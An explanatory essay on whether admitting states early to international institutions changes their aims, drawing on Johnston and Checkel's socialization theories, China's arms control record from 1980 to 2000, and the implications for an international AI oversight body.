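# Does joining an international institution change what a state wants? Early admission, socialization and AI governance

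## What is the case for admitting states before they are ready?

International institutions are organizations and standing agreements, usually founded by treaty, through which states set rules for one another and check whether members keep them. Their founders must decide what to do about candidates that fall well short of the rules, either because they lack the laws or trained staff or because their governments do not want the limits. The founders can admit such a state now and hope that membership changes it, or require it to change first. Western governments faced this choice with China and post-communist Europe in the 1990s, and they would face it again if they founded an international agency to oversee artificial intelligence (AI).

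Low-bar entry requires little or no change in a state's policy before it is admitted. The alternative, conditionality, means offering membership or another benefit only after a state has made specified changes. Most real entry rules fall somewhere between the two. According to *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, the institutions that the United States promoted after 1945 had relatively low barriers to participation, but states always had to meet some requirement to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank.

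Founders also choose the order in which states join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observe in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that many multilateral organizations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope for and then expand. The founders may therefore intend to admit an outside state later, and the dispute over its admission is often about timing.

### Changed aims and changed conduct

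The argument for low-bar entry rests on socialization, in which a newcomer takes part in a group and comes to adopt its ways of acting or its aims. A change in aims is called preference change. It means that the state wants different outcomes, where "wants" is shorthand for the aims its government pursues. Adaptation is a change in how a state pursues the same aims, made because its incentives or circumstances have changed. Moravcsik (2022) makes the same distinction in the assumptions of liberal international relations theory, which treats preferences as ends and holds that states look for the most efficient means to their ends, whatever those ends are.

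Suppose a man's health insurer offers a discount to customers who run three times a week, so he joins a running club and starts running that often. This is adaptation, because he still wants a cheaper policy and has only changed what he does to get one. A year later the insurer withdraws the discount. If he keeps running because he has come to enjoy it for its own sake, his preferences have changed. Counting his runs while the discount lasted would not have shown which had happened. Even the fact that he kept running would not be conclusive, since he might have found that the club is a good place to meet clients.

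New information can change behavior without changing aims. Perhaps a doctor in the club tells him that running helps his blood pressure more than he had thought, so he keeps running. His aim of being healthy is unchanged, but the new habit may last as long as he believes the doctor. Similarly, an institution that supplied good information might improve a state's conduct for decades without changing what the state wants. The case for early admission therefore does not depend on preference change, provided that something else sustains the new conduct once the rewards have gone.

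### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument has five premises, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Participation exposes officials to information, colleagues and standards that they would not otherwise meet. Records of who attended which meetings, and how often, can establish most of this. They have to be read against what the officials knew already, because a diplomat who follows the foreign journals and goes to the academic conferences gains less from a seat at the table.

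2. This exposure changes the officials, or the ministries they work for. Speeches are weak evidence here, since an official can pick up a vocabulary without believing a word of it. Checkel, in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, went further in studying two expert committees of the Council of Europe, the human rights organization in Strasbourg. He interviewed members in five rounds over five years. He asked whether their own thinking had changed, and had them rank coercion, bargaining, persuasion and imitation as descriptions of their meetings. He then compared the answers with confidential summaries of nearly all the meetings. In the committee on nationality, at least two people appeared to rethink their views in a fundamental way. The committee on national minorities mostly bargained from fixed positions throughout its five years. Checkel concedes that his method does not get inside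 anyone's head, and two apparent conversions are a modest return on that much work.

3. The changed officials or ministries change state policy. A delegate who comes home convinced still has to win over a defence ministry, a trade ministry or a party leadership that never attended the meetings. The evidence needed is a trail from the delegation to the decision: who argued for the new policy, who resisted, and whether the decision would have gone the other way without the people whom the institution had changed.

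4. The change outlasts the incentives that came with membership. Checkel separates compliance under coercion, compliance out of self-interest and compliance because a rule seems legitimate. He expects self-interested compliance to be tenuous, since the calculation shifts when the incentives do, and expects internalized compliance to endure. He presents this as intuitively obvious, which leaves the testing to others. A good test would be a case in which the rewards or the outside pressure fell away, or compliance became expensive, and the state carried on regardless.

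5. Exclusion would forgo the change. This is a claim about a history that did not happen, so the evidence has to come from comparison, either with similar states that stayed outside or with the same state before it joined.

Members may behave better than outsiders because of who was let in, a problem treaty scholars have studied for two decades. Screening occurs when entry conditions keep out states not already willing to comply, while constraining means that the obligations a member has accepted change its conduct, whatever it wanted before. Researchers had found that states generally keep the treaties they sign. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the commitment compels them to comply or whether the conditions that led them to sign also explain their compliance. She studied Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, under which members give up restrictions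 on payments for ordinary international transactions. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias is a real problem but disputed her theory and results. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time.

When an institution has high entry standards, its members' good conduct is weak evidence of the effect of membership, because the standards may have selected states that already behaved well. Formal entry conditions explain less of that conduct when the standards are low, but two explanations other than socialization remain. A government may apply because it is already changing course, or its obligations may constrain it without changing its aims.

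### Engaging China in the 1990s

The Clinton administration used the catchphrase "constructive engagement" for its effort to bring China into the international community as a power that follows widely accepted norms. Johnston (2007) notes in *Social States*, a study of Chinese diplomats in security institutions, that Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations pursued a similar policy.

President Bill Clinton set out the reasoning in *Remarks to the Asia Society and the United States-China Education Foundation Board* (1997), delivered on 24 October, a few days before President Jiang Zemin arrived for a state visit. He argued that progress on security, trade, arms control, crime and the environment would draw China into the institutions that were setting the ground rules for the next century. He wanted China to help write and enforce those rules as well as follow them. He said China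 had stood apart from the international community twenty-five years earlier, but now belonged to more than 1,000 international organizations and had joined several arms control treaties. Earlier that year, in remarks printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), he had presented steady engagement as a way to help China choose integration, while granting that China would decide its own destiny.

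According to Clinton, his opponents believed that Chinese and American interests were bound to conflict, doubted that the Chinese system would keep evolving, and wanted to contain or confront China before it grew stronger. He replied mainly by describing the harm exclusion would do. Isolation, he said, would encourage Chinese hostility, end cooperation on weapons proliferation and make China less likely to follow international rules. Nobody could check these predictions against a China that had stayed outside. His remark that allies would not support isolation is easier to test, and it raises a separate difficulty, since a government cannot exclude a state that its partners insist on dealing with. Clinton (1998), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, repeated the point the following year, warning that the United States would end up isolating itself.

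Parts of the 1997 speech fit the socialization argument badly. When Clinton explained why China should tighten its controls on weapons exports, he appealed to stability near its borders, an aim its leaders presumably already had. He expected much of the liberalizing influence to come from outside international institutions, through foreign investment, satellite television and the internet, which then had 150,000 accounts in China. These would affect the wider population more than diplomats. He also did not propose low-bar entry to every institution. He supported China's admission to the World Trade Organization but said that China must in turn dramatically improve access for foreign goods and services. Engagement mixed early inclusion in some bodies with conditions for joining others, which makes it hard to credit any later change to one or the other.

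The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Representative Nancy Pelosi, a leading congressional opponent of the policy, accused Clinton of whitewashing China's record. He had spoken at the Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, and Pelosi said China was still jamming its programmes. If she was right, a government could join many international bodies and still keep foreign information from its own people.

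### What constructivists and rationalists disagree about

According to Johnston, the governments that practised engagement have never been very clear about how socialization is supposed to work. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether socialization is needed to explain states' behaviour at all. Rationalists take actors' aims as given and assume they pursue them as efficiently as they can. In this view, institutions change incentives and information, and a state that behaves better after joining has usually found that doing so serves its existing aims. Constructivists hold that a state's aims are partly formed through its dealings with others, so those dealings can change what it wants.

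An earlier article, *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (Johnston 2001), reviewed how each school had handled socialization. Neorealists, who explain state behaviour by the distribution of power among states with no government above them, understood socialization as a selection process in which states that fail to balance against the power of others do badly and drop out. Contractual institutionalists, rationalists who study institutions as bargains, largely set socialization aside, partly because changes in preferences are hard to observe. Constructivists placed it at the centre of their theory but had mostly not examined how it works. Johnston therefore criticized constructivists as well as their rivals, and proposed studying persuasion and the influence of social approval as separate processes.

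The two sides can mean different things by "persuasion". Rational-choice scholars often use it for a strategic manoeuvre that leaves the other party's preferences unchanged. Checkel calls this thin persuasion and contrasts it with thick persuasion, in which argument changes what someone thinks. He doubts a popular way of linking the two, the idea that a government that endorses a norm for selfish reasons will come to believe in it. "Well maybe", he writes, and asks for a theory of how this happens and proof that it ever does. If it does, insincere entrants weaken the case for early admission less, because they could come to believe in the norms after years of pretending.

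The division between constructivists and rationalists is not complete. *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges* (2005), the closing essay of a collection on socialization in Europe, interprets each of the preceding studies in both constructivist and rationalist terms, and concludes that rational choice has much to contribute to a subject that constructivists had treated as their own. The disagreement has practical consequences for an institution's founders. If the rationalists are right about a given member, the institution will have to monitor and reward its good conduct for as long as it belongs. If the constructivists are right, the founders should care a good deal about which officials attend and whom they meet there, and some of the rewards could eventually end.

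### Three kinds of AI laggard

An AI laggard is a state that trails the leading members in its regulation of AI, its capacity to oversee AI, or its willingness to accept limits. A state may trail in all three, but the case for admitting it early is different for each.

Some states have few or no rules for AI developers because their legislatures have not yet taken up the subject, and their officials may have no settled view to defend. Checkel reports that newcomers to an issue are more open to persuasion. In Ukraine in the early 1990s, Soviet rule had left few home-grown specialists in citizenship policy, and the head of the presidential citizenship department had previously researched constitutional law and local self-government. People drafting their country's first AI law could be in a similar position. Other states lack rules because their governments considered regulation and decided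 against it.

A state may want to oversee AI but lack engineers who can test a model, or the money and legal powers to inspect a company. Membership could provide training and shared test results, which could improve the state's conduct without changing its aims, so socialization matters little in this case. Requiring such a state to qualify first may also be self-defeating if membership is how it would have gained the skills needed for entry.

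Some states have the laboratories and expertise but are unwilling to accept limits because their governments think they would lose too much. More training would not change such a state's position. It might change its behavior if members offered enough in return, but an advocate of early admission who expects it to accept limits after the rewards end has to show that membership would change its aims, or at least its beliefs about the risks it runs. Such a state also has the strongest motive to use its seat to weaken the rules, which is the danger of dilution.

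## How could membership change what a state wants?

An institution can change how a member state behaves without changing anyone's mind, either by rewarding and penalizing it or by shifting domestic power towards groups that already favoured cooperation. In *Socialization in International Institutions*, Johnston (2003) accepts that both happen but argues that socialization can work alongside them. In *Social States*, he divides socialization into three smaller processes: mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

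Each process has to begin with a person, because states attend meetings through their delegates. Suppose a government has just joined a body whose members report their arms exports to one another every year. The government's defence ministry believes secrecy protects the country, and its cabinet joined mainly because the neighbours had. The government sends Marta, a mid-career diplomat who has never worked on arms exports. In this fictional example, Marta goes through the three processes in turn over her first three years, though real delegates may experience them in another order or all at once.

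### Mimicking

In her first months Marta does not know which documents matter, who speaks first or what a report should look like, so she copies the delegation sitting next to hers. She adopts its reporting form and vocabulary, and asks her ministry for a technical adviser because the other delegations have one. This is mimicking, which means copying a group's procedures and habits to cope in an unfamiliar setting. It differs from emulation, in which a government compares several models and copies the one that works best, because Marta copies the form before she knows whether it is any good.

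Marta copies because copying gets her through the meeting. Her country will exist whether or not it fills in the form properly, so this is not the selection that neorealists have in mind, in which states that fail to adapt die out. Johnston doubts that such selection operates at all, since the death rate of states fell dramatically in the later twentieth century.

Her copying creates paperwork for the ministry. The form she copied has a column for each category of weapon, so someone at home has to count the weapons, and the customs service has to pass on its records. If the work recurs every year, the ministry may set up a small office to do it. The people in that office gain expertise, a budget and a reason to want the reports to continue. National policy has then changed slightly, even though no minister has decided that openness is good.

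The defence ministry can stop this by refusing to hand over the figures, in which case Marta submits a report that is well formatted but contains little information. Mimicking also ends with experience, because by her second year Marta knows which practices the other members take seriously and can drop the rest. The copying should therefore be short-lived, but the office may last because closing it requires a decision.

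### Social influence

By her second year Marta knows what she is doing, but she also knows that the defence ministry intends to leave half the columns blank. At the annual conference the chair names and thanks the states that have filed complete reports, and delegates from countries her government admires ask why hers has not. She cables home that the country will soon be one of only four listed as having filed incomplete reports. Her foreign minister hopes to host a regional summit and enjoys his reputation as a statesman, so he gets the cabinet to overrule the defence ministry, although neither he nor Marta thinks any better of openness than before.

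Social influence means conforming to win approval and status, or to avoid shame, without believing that the group is right. Constructivists often fail to distinguish it from persuasion, calling both normative pressure, but Johnston points out that a person under social influence is still calculating. The reward is status, which the person values for itself. A government that protects its reputation to attract loans is instead responding to a material incentive, and officials may not always know whether they are seeking status or material gain.

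The process works only if the state has an audience it identifies with, at least a little. Praise from governments he despises would mean nothing to Marta's minister. Decision by consensus can add to the pressure. Drawing on research into the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, Johnston argues that a state that blocks a consensus appears to oppose the body's whole purpose, while a state that loses a vote can more easily present its objection as principled.

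Social influence can change national policy without going through the specialists. A leader who cares about the country's image can order a change without anyone first winning an argument about arms exports. Pressure may also come from inside the country. Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, describes how campaign groups and trade unions use international norms against their own governments, whose leaders then comply because continuing to refuse would hurt them. He suggests calling this "social sanctioning".

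Social pressure fails when leaders care more about a different audience. If voters cheer a minister for standing up to foreigners, the chair's list gives the minister useful publicity. Where the pressure works, the new conduct should last as long as someone whose opinion the government values is watching. It should weaken if the group loses prestige or stops publishing the list, and conduct that nobody can observe may not change at all.

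### Persuasion

In her third year Marta joins a nine-person working group that meets privately every month. A retired inspector from another delegation, whom the others all trust, goes through two old cases in which neighbours overestimated a secret arms purchase and bought more weapons in response. Marta argues with him over several sessions. Then she checks her own country's files, finds a third case, and concludes that the defence ministry is wrong about secrecy.

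Johnston draws on social psychology to identify three influences on whether an argument persuades someone, which usually work together. The first is the content of the argument, because the listener weighs the evidence against what she already believes. The second is the speaker, since people give more credence to recognized experts, colleagues they like and the settled view of a group they value. The third is the listener's own history. Views formed through personal experience are harder to change by argument than views picked up second hand, and people who have committed themselves to a position dislike looking inconsistent. Marta arrived with no position on arms exports. The inspector would have found it harder to persuade a colonel who had spent his career guarding export secrets.

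Persuasion is broader than preference change. It has given Marta a new view of how to keep her country safe, but her aim is the same. Johnston's definition of persuasion covers beliefs about cause and effect as well as attitudes, and Checkel defines it as a change in attitudes about cause and effect. Evidence of persuasion is therefore not enough to show that someone has a new aim. Marta would have a new aim if she had come to value her neighbours' security for its own sake, or to think openness right even when it left her own country slightly worse off.

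A rationalist could describe Marta's third year as ordinary learning, in which she updated her beliefs on new evidence. Checkel grants that two of his conditions for persuasion, an unfamiliar situation and few fixed beliefs, might also explain that kind of learning. He distinguishes persuasion by its social conditions, namely who is speaking, how they argue and how private the room is. This answers only part of the objection, because a trusted inspector is a better source of information than a stranger, so a rationalist would also expect Marta to believe him more readily. The effect of liking is harder for a rationalist to explain. If she gives more weight to the same evidence when it comes from people she has grown fond of, and her fondness tells her nothing about their reliability, then their company has influenced her in a way that the information alone would not have.

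Persuasion does not necessarily make anyone more cooperative. Johnston points out that people can also convince one another that they are rivals, and Checkel notes a parallel with groupthink, in which a close-knit group talks itself into a poor decision. The newcomer may also persuade the other participants. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of *Social States*, Olson (2012) objects that the book concentrates on how the Chinese side changed and ignores how the other participants changed.

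### From the delegate to the state

Mimicking affects national policy through routine, and social influence affects it through a leader's concern for image. Persuasion works less directly, because Marta has to convince people who did not attend the meetings. Checkel stresses that officials who join an international committee already belong to organizations at home. Marta works at her ministry every day and attends the working group only once a month. Checkel also expects domestic beliefs to be hardest to change once agencies and laws embody them, and her country's secrecy rules are written into a statute and backed by a defence department.

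She still has some ways to influence policy. She can brief the minister, draft a paragraph for his next speech, or commission a study from outside experts to supply arguments she lacks. She can also take sceptical colleagues to the meetings, or wait until she is senior enough to decide. Johnston traces steps like these in China, the main test case for his theory.

Johnston expects persuasion to work best on delegates whose capital gives them a good deal of freedom, either because the subject is technical or because their superiors do not much care about it. But a ministry that ignores the committee may also ignore Marta's memo. She has the best chance of changing policy when the subject is so obscure that nobody at home has formed a view and the ministry adopts hers. If arms exports become a major issue and the army takes an interest, her influence would matter more, but she would have less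 freedom to use it.

Membership might also help Marta's side without changing anyone's mind. It gives the foreign ministry a new office, foreign contacts and a reason to attend cabinet discussions of arms exports. If the ministry favoured openness all along, policy has changed because the ministry has gained influence. Rationalist scholars of institutions usually look for this sort of explanation. From outside, it can look very much like persuasion, and the best way to tell the two apart is to find out what the officials thought before the country joined.

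Persuasion should produce the most durable change in a person, since Marta would want to file the report even if the chair stopped thanking anyone. But it changes only a few people, and foreign ministries rotate their staff. If her ministry posts her to Lisbon and replaces her with a sceptic, the state may lose what she learned, unless she has put it into a law, a manual or her successor's training. The small office that began with a borrowed form could continue after she leaves, because its work does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

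### Checkel's three mechanisms

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguishes between strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. Strategic calculation is a response to rewards and penalties, whether in money or standing. In role playing, officials do what others expect of someone in their position, without weighing the consequences each time and without having to agree. In normative suasion, officials are persuaded by argument and adopt the new view as their own.

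Normative suasion and Johnston's persuasion are nearly identical. Social influence falls under strategic calculation, since Marta's minister weighed embarrassment against secrecy. But strategic calculation also covers loans and trade sanctions, which Johnston treats as a rival explanation to socialization. Role playing loosely resembles mimicking, since neither requires conviction or a careful weighing of consequences. But newcomers mimic while they are still learning what to do, whereas role playing can continue for a whole career. In her tenth year, Marta might file the report simply because delegates are expected to.

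Checkel and Johnston would classify Marta's second year differently. Checkel does not count calculation by itself as socialization, because the official has not internalized anything. Johnston does count a state that cooperates for the sake of its standing, because it has responded to a social effect that theories of material interest leave out. A researcher using Checkel's scheme will therefore tend to find less socialization than one using Johnston's, even in the same archive.

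### Why the conditions conflict

Checkel lists five conditions under which argument is more likely to change minds:

- The listener faces a new issue, a crisis or a serious policy failure, and so has a motive to think about new information.
- The listener has few ingrained beliefs that contradict the message.
- The speaker is an authoritative member of a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong.
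- The speaker reasons with the listener and does not lecture or make demands.
- They meet in a private setting with little political pressure.

Johnston adds repeated contact, because people tend to like those they see often, and freedom from close control by the home government. He applies these conditions to institutional design and expects persuasion to be most common where the membership is small, members recognize one or two among them as authorities, decisions require consensus, and the task is to deliberate, with no obvious benefits to divide up.

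For social influence, his 2001 article, *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, favours nearly the opposite conditions. These are a large membership, so that praise and blame accumulate, decisions that put each state's position on record, and delegates who speak for their governments. No single meeting can satisfy both sets of conditions. Marta could admit in a room of nine that she had not thought of something, but she would read out her instructions in a hall with 150 delegations and a press gallery. The nine, however, could do little to her government's reputation, because nobody outside the room would know what it had said.

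Johnston also differs from the rationalists on group size. They tend to see extra members as a drawback, because more members bring more divergent interests and make cheating harder to detect and punish. That is a reason to start with a few committed states and expand later, the sequence that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observed. In Johnston's account of social influence, an extra member can help by enlarging the audience. He does favour small groups for persuasion, but these have to include some states that do not already want strict rules, whereas a rationalist would choose states that do.

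The evidence for these conditions is thin. Much of it comes from laboratory experiments in social psychology, a literature that Checkel says contains contradictions, and he concedes that his two case studies, of Germany and Ukraine, could not separate the effects of his five conditions. Johnston reports that security institutions in the Asia-Pacific vary too little for a systematic test. Scholars also disagree about whether a large public audience helps persuasion. Checkel reports that research on human rights led by Risse, Ropp and Sikkink contradicts his own conclusion, because it suggests that politicians who endorse rights before a large public find it hard to back down and eventually come to believe what they said. Checkel's doubts that insincere endorsement turns into belief apply here too. If those doubts are wrong, a large public conference could persuade states as well as shame them,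 and the conflict between designing for persuasion and designing for shaming would be milder than Johnston's scheme implies.

Founders can try to combine the benefits of public and private meetings by holding a public conference each year and running small working groups in between. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that had 22 members when Johnston described it, could move its most contentious topics into unofficial meetings, which officials attended in a personal capacity. There, a proposal could lose its association with the government that first made it. The order of the meetings probably matters. People resist abandoning a position they have committed to, so a delegate who has defended secrecy before the full conference will find it harder to reconsider in the working group. A delegate who changes her mind in private first can strengthen her new view by announcing it in public.

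### Telling the processes apart

Marta's country files the same report whichever process is at work, so a researcher cannot identify the cause from the report alone. Johnston sets four requirements for a finding of persuasion. The setting must be suited to persuasion. After the state joins, its arguments must move towards those that prevail in the institution. Its conduct must then change in line with the new arguments, and material payments or threats must have played no part in the decision. The last requirement is especially hard to meet, because the researcher must show that something did not happen, and ministries often keep their records closed.

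Checkel adds a consistency test. Officials who are only reciting a line are likely to give different reasons in different settings, and those who are merely imitating others can offer little reasoning. The test is useful but fallible, since a disciplined diplomat can keep a story straight for years. Several processes may also operate at once, as they would if Marta's government received a loan in the same month she changed her mind. Each process therefore only tends to leave the traces listed in the table, and a case is convincing only when several traces support the same explanation.

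| Process | Reasons officials give in private | When conduct changes | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material incentives | Aid, trade, security guarantees, or fear of losing them | Soon after another state or the institution makes an offer or threat | Conduct reverts when the reward or threat ends |
| Mimicking | Little beyond "this is how everyone does it" | In the first months, often before anyone at home has studied the issue | Copied practices lapse as officials gain experience, unless an office now exists to carry them on |
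| Social influence | Image, isolation and reluctance to be the last holdout, with doubts about the rule itself | Shortly before a conference, vote or published list, or as other holdouts give way | Conduct slips where nobody can observe it, or when the group loses prestige |
| Persuasion | The merits of the rule, in much the same terms at home and abroad | After long discussion, with new arguments appearing before new conduct | Conduct continues without reward or audience, and officials defend it against colleagues at home |

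## What changed in China's arms control conduct between 1980 and 2000?

At the start of 1980, China had not joined most of the world's arms control agreements. By the end of 2000, it had joined the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, signed a ban on nuclear tests and accepted limits on its landmines. Johnston studied this shift partly because China seemed unlikely to be socialized. Its officials had long seen security as a contest in which one state's gain is another's loss, an outlook scholars call realpolitik. Some of the agreements also restricted weapons that China's army wanted to develop or sell.

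### China's position before 1980

The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations only in 1971, after other governments had concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which reserves nuclear weapons for the states that had tested one before 1967. Sha Zukang, China's leading arms control negotiator in the 1990s, said in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016) that Chinese officials had previously seen no reason to join treaties that others had written without them. He also recalled more than three decades of American sanctions and nuclear threats from both superpowers, which he said had driven China to build the bomb it tested in 1964. He added that many people thought the NPT discriminated against states without nuclear weapons.

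Ideology was also an obstacle. According to Johnston's chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno's *International Relations Theory and the Asia-Pacific* (2003), for example, China's leaders had to revise the Leninist thesis that war was inevitable before the country could join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in the early 1980s. They did not necessarily expect a war soon, but as long as the thesis stood, opponents of joining capitalist institutions could cite Mao in their support. Attempts to change it in the late 1970s met resistance.

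Johnston calls China a "novice" in international institutions. It started from a lower level of participation than any other major power, perhaps in the century, and then joined institutions faster than the others had. A novice is a useful case for his study because its officials have fewer settled positions, so any effect of membership should be easier to see.

### How low the bar was

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiate worldwide arms control treaties, admitted China without requiring any change in its policy. When the UN General Assembly redesigned the body in 1978, it left a place open for each of the five nuclear-weapon states, and China took its place in February 1980. The Conference decides by consensus, so Chinese diplomats could block any proposal from the day they joined.

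The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, asked slightly more of new members. Its board must be satisfied that a candidate will carry out the duties of membership, but a state can join without opening its own plants to inspectors. China joined in January 1984 and said it would require its nuclear customers to accept the agency's inspections. Four years later, it volunteered some of its civilian plants for inspection.

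A state joins the NPT by depositing a document, and no committee decides whether to admit it. China had tested a bomb in time to count as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could keep its arsenal. Its new duties were not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons and to insist on inspections when it sold them nuclear material. China deposited its document in March 1992. Sha, who remembered the year as 1993, told Heilmann that China issued a statement of reservations when it joined.

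The founders of the ASEAN Regional Forum designed it to attract sceptics. According to Johnston, they didn't want any aggrieved state left outside to undermine it. They kept the Forum informal, promised not to interfere in members' internal affairs, and had the chair declare a consensus after long consultation instead of holding votes. This suited China's foreign ministry, whose diplomats would have struggled to defend the Forum to leaders in Beijing if China had been losing recorded votes.

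China therefore gave up little to enter any of these four bodies. The test ban and the amended landmine protocol, by contrast, limit a state's own weapons. Advocates of low-bar entry hope for this sequence, in which a state joins when little is required of it and accepts more demanding commitments later. The dates below show that China made most of its more demanding commitments in the 1990s, at least a decade after it took its seat in Geneva. A state that signs a treaty declares only that it intends to be bound, and the treaty becomes binding on it through ratification or accession.

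| Date | Body or agreement | China's step |
|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | Committee on Disarmament (Conference on Disarmament from 1984) | Takes its seat |
| April 1982 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Ratifies, having signed in September 1981 |
| January 1984 | IAEA | Becomes a member |
| November 1984 | Biological Weapons Convention | Accedes |
| March 1992 | NPT | Accedes |
| July 1994 | ASEAN Regional Forum | Attends the first meeting |
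| May 1995 | NPT | Joins the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely |
| April 1996 | Five-power agreement on military confidence-building along shared borders | Signs with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan |
| July 1996 | Nuclear testing | Conducts its last test and announces a moratorium |
| September 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signs, but has not ratified by the end of 2000 |
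| April 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratifies, having signed in January 1993 |
| November 1998 | Amended landmine protocol | Ratifies, having accepted the text in May 1996 |

### How Johnston gathered his evidence

Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners. Olson reports that the interviews took place between 1996 and 2001 and were all anonymous. Anonymity probably made the officials more candid, but readers cannot check who said what or whether the speakers had an interest in appearing to have changed their views. Secrecy in Chinese security policy made other evidence scarce, though for the ASEAN Regional Forum Johnston could also draw on conference papers, official speeches and Chinese writing meant only for internal circulation.

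Johnston's tests start from a disagreement about realpolitik. One view is that the international system forces states to distrust one another, in which case years of meetings about cooperation should not change how a security-minded government talks or acts. The other is that realpolitik is a set of beliefs officials have learned, which contact with people who hold other beliefs might weaken even if the balance of power stays the same. Johnston looked for this change in the officials who attended the meetings, and then for signs of it in China's conduct.

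He used the Conference on Disarmament as his case of mimicking, the test ban and the landmine protocol as his cases of social influence, and the ASEAN Regional Forum as his case of persuasion.

### Copying the experts in Geneva

China joined the Conference on Disarmament with few people who knew about arms control. In Johnston's account, which David Ambrosetti summarized in a 2010 review of *Social States*, Chinese officials responded by copying how other members organized themselves. They learned to write working papers in the expected form and adopted the expected tone, making technical arguments instead of speeches denouncing the great powers.

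A group of arms control specialists developed in the foreign ministry to do this work. Its main rivals were the army and the scientists and manufacturers in charge of China's nuclear arsenal. But the negotiations were becoming faster and more complicated, and the government needed someone to coordinate its replies. The specialists had the technical knowledge and the contacts in Geneva, and they eventually took the lead in coordinating policy between ministries. In 1997 the foreign ministry created a separate department for arms control and disarmament.

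The community of specialists included scientists as well as diplomats. One was the physicist Li Bin. According to a biographical note by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he directed the arms control division of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, held a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton, and joined a Chinese delegation in 1996. People like him could tell the foreign ministry how a proposed limit would affect China's weapons, so the ministry no longer had to rely on the army's judgment.

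Johnston infers mimicking from this record, and the best evidence is the borrowed form of the papers and arguments. The growth in staff is weaker evidence, because any ministry facing more complicated talks would need more people, whether or not it was imitating others.

China gave up little militarily by sitting in the Conference, but its army and weapons establishment lost some control over policy. Once many officials had careers in arms control, the government also had a permanent group of people who wanted China to stay in the talks. Johnston treats their influence within the bureaucracy as the lasting effect of the copying. He does not need to claim that the specialists had come to want disarmament, and one could not infer it from the routines they adopted.

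### How a negotiator reversed a decision in 1995

Sha's interview with Heilmann contains an example of what such specialists could do. In 1995 the members of the NPT met in New York to decide whether to extend the treaty for 25 years, for several such periods or indefinitely. Sha had worked for an indefinite extension from his post abroad. When he reached New York, he learned that the officials who wanted 25 years had won the argument in Beijing. The foreign minister, Qian Qichen, formally led the delegation but stayed for only one day of the debate, so Sha was in charge in practice.

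Sha says he persuaded his leaders and colleagues to reverse the decision, and recalls making three arguments. First, many sponsors of the proposal for indefinite extension were small developing countries on good terms with China, and it would be "politically wrong" to oppose them. Second, other states would take a 25-year limit as a sign that they could start preparing for a legal bomb. Third, almost 100 of the 178 members already sponsored the proposal, more than the majority the treaty required, so a Chinese objection would achieve nothing.

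A claim of socialization needs this kind of evidence linking a delegate to a decision, and the account is unusually frank. It is also one man's memory, 21 years later, of an episode that reflects well on him. His arguments appealed to several motives. The one about developing countries concerned China's standing with an audience it valued, while the warning about new nuclear states appealed to a security aim that China's leaders already had. Even if every detail is right, the episode is clearer evidence that a specialist changed a policy than that an institution changed what China wanted.

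### The test ban talks, 1994 to 1996

Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran in the Conference on Disarmament from January 1994 to August 1996. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account of the Chinese side published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes them as the first important multilateral disarmament treaty negotiations in which China took part from beginning to end. In October 1993 China had promised to help conclude the treaty no later than 1996. It submitted many working papers and proposed revisions to the text, and its diplomats met those of the other four nuclear powers every week.

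China conducted two nuclear tests in each year of the talks. Rebecca Johnson followed the negotiations in Geneva for a group of non-governmental organizations. Her history, *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), has a section on the Chinese and French tests that followed the NPT conference of May 1995, where both governments had just promised restraint.

China's opening demands would have made the ban looser in some places and harder to enforce in others:

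- **Peaceful explosions.** China wanted an exemption for nuclear explosions with civilian uses, such as large excavations. It gave this up in June 1996. In return, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a conference held every ten years may consider the question again if a member asks.
- **Foreign intelligence.** Chinese negotiators did not want members to use their own satellites and other national intelligence as grounds for demanding an inspection, because only technically advanced states had much of it. The final treaty allows such evidence.
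- **Inspections.** They feared that rivals would abuse inspections on Chinese soil, and asked that two-thirds of the treaty's executive council approve each one. They settled for 30 votes out of 51, which is four fewer than two-thirds.
- **No first use.** China wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and dropped the demand.
- **Entry into force.** China insisted that the treaty should take effect only when every state capable of testing had joined. It largely got its way, since 44 named states must ratify first.

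CISAC reports that China held out longest on inspections and entry into force, and these were also the two issues on which it did best. China's concessions were real, but it bargained hard and knew which clauses mattered most to it.

China conducted its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium. In September the UN General Assembly approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes with evident satisfaction that China signed on 24 September, immediately after the United States, the host country.

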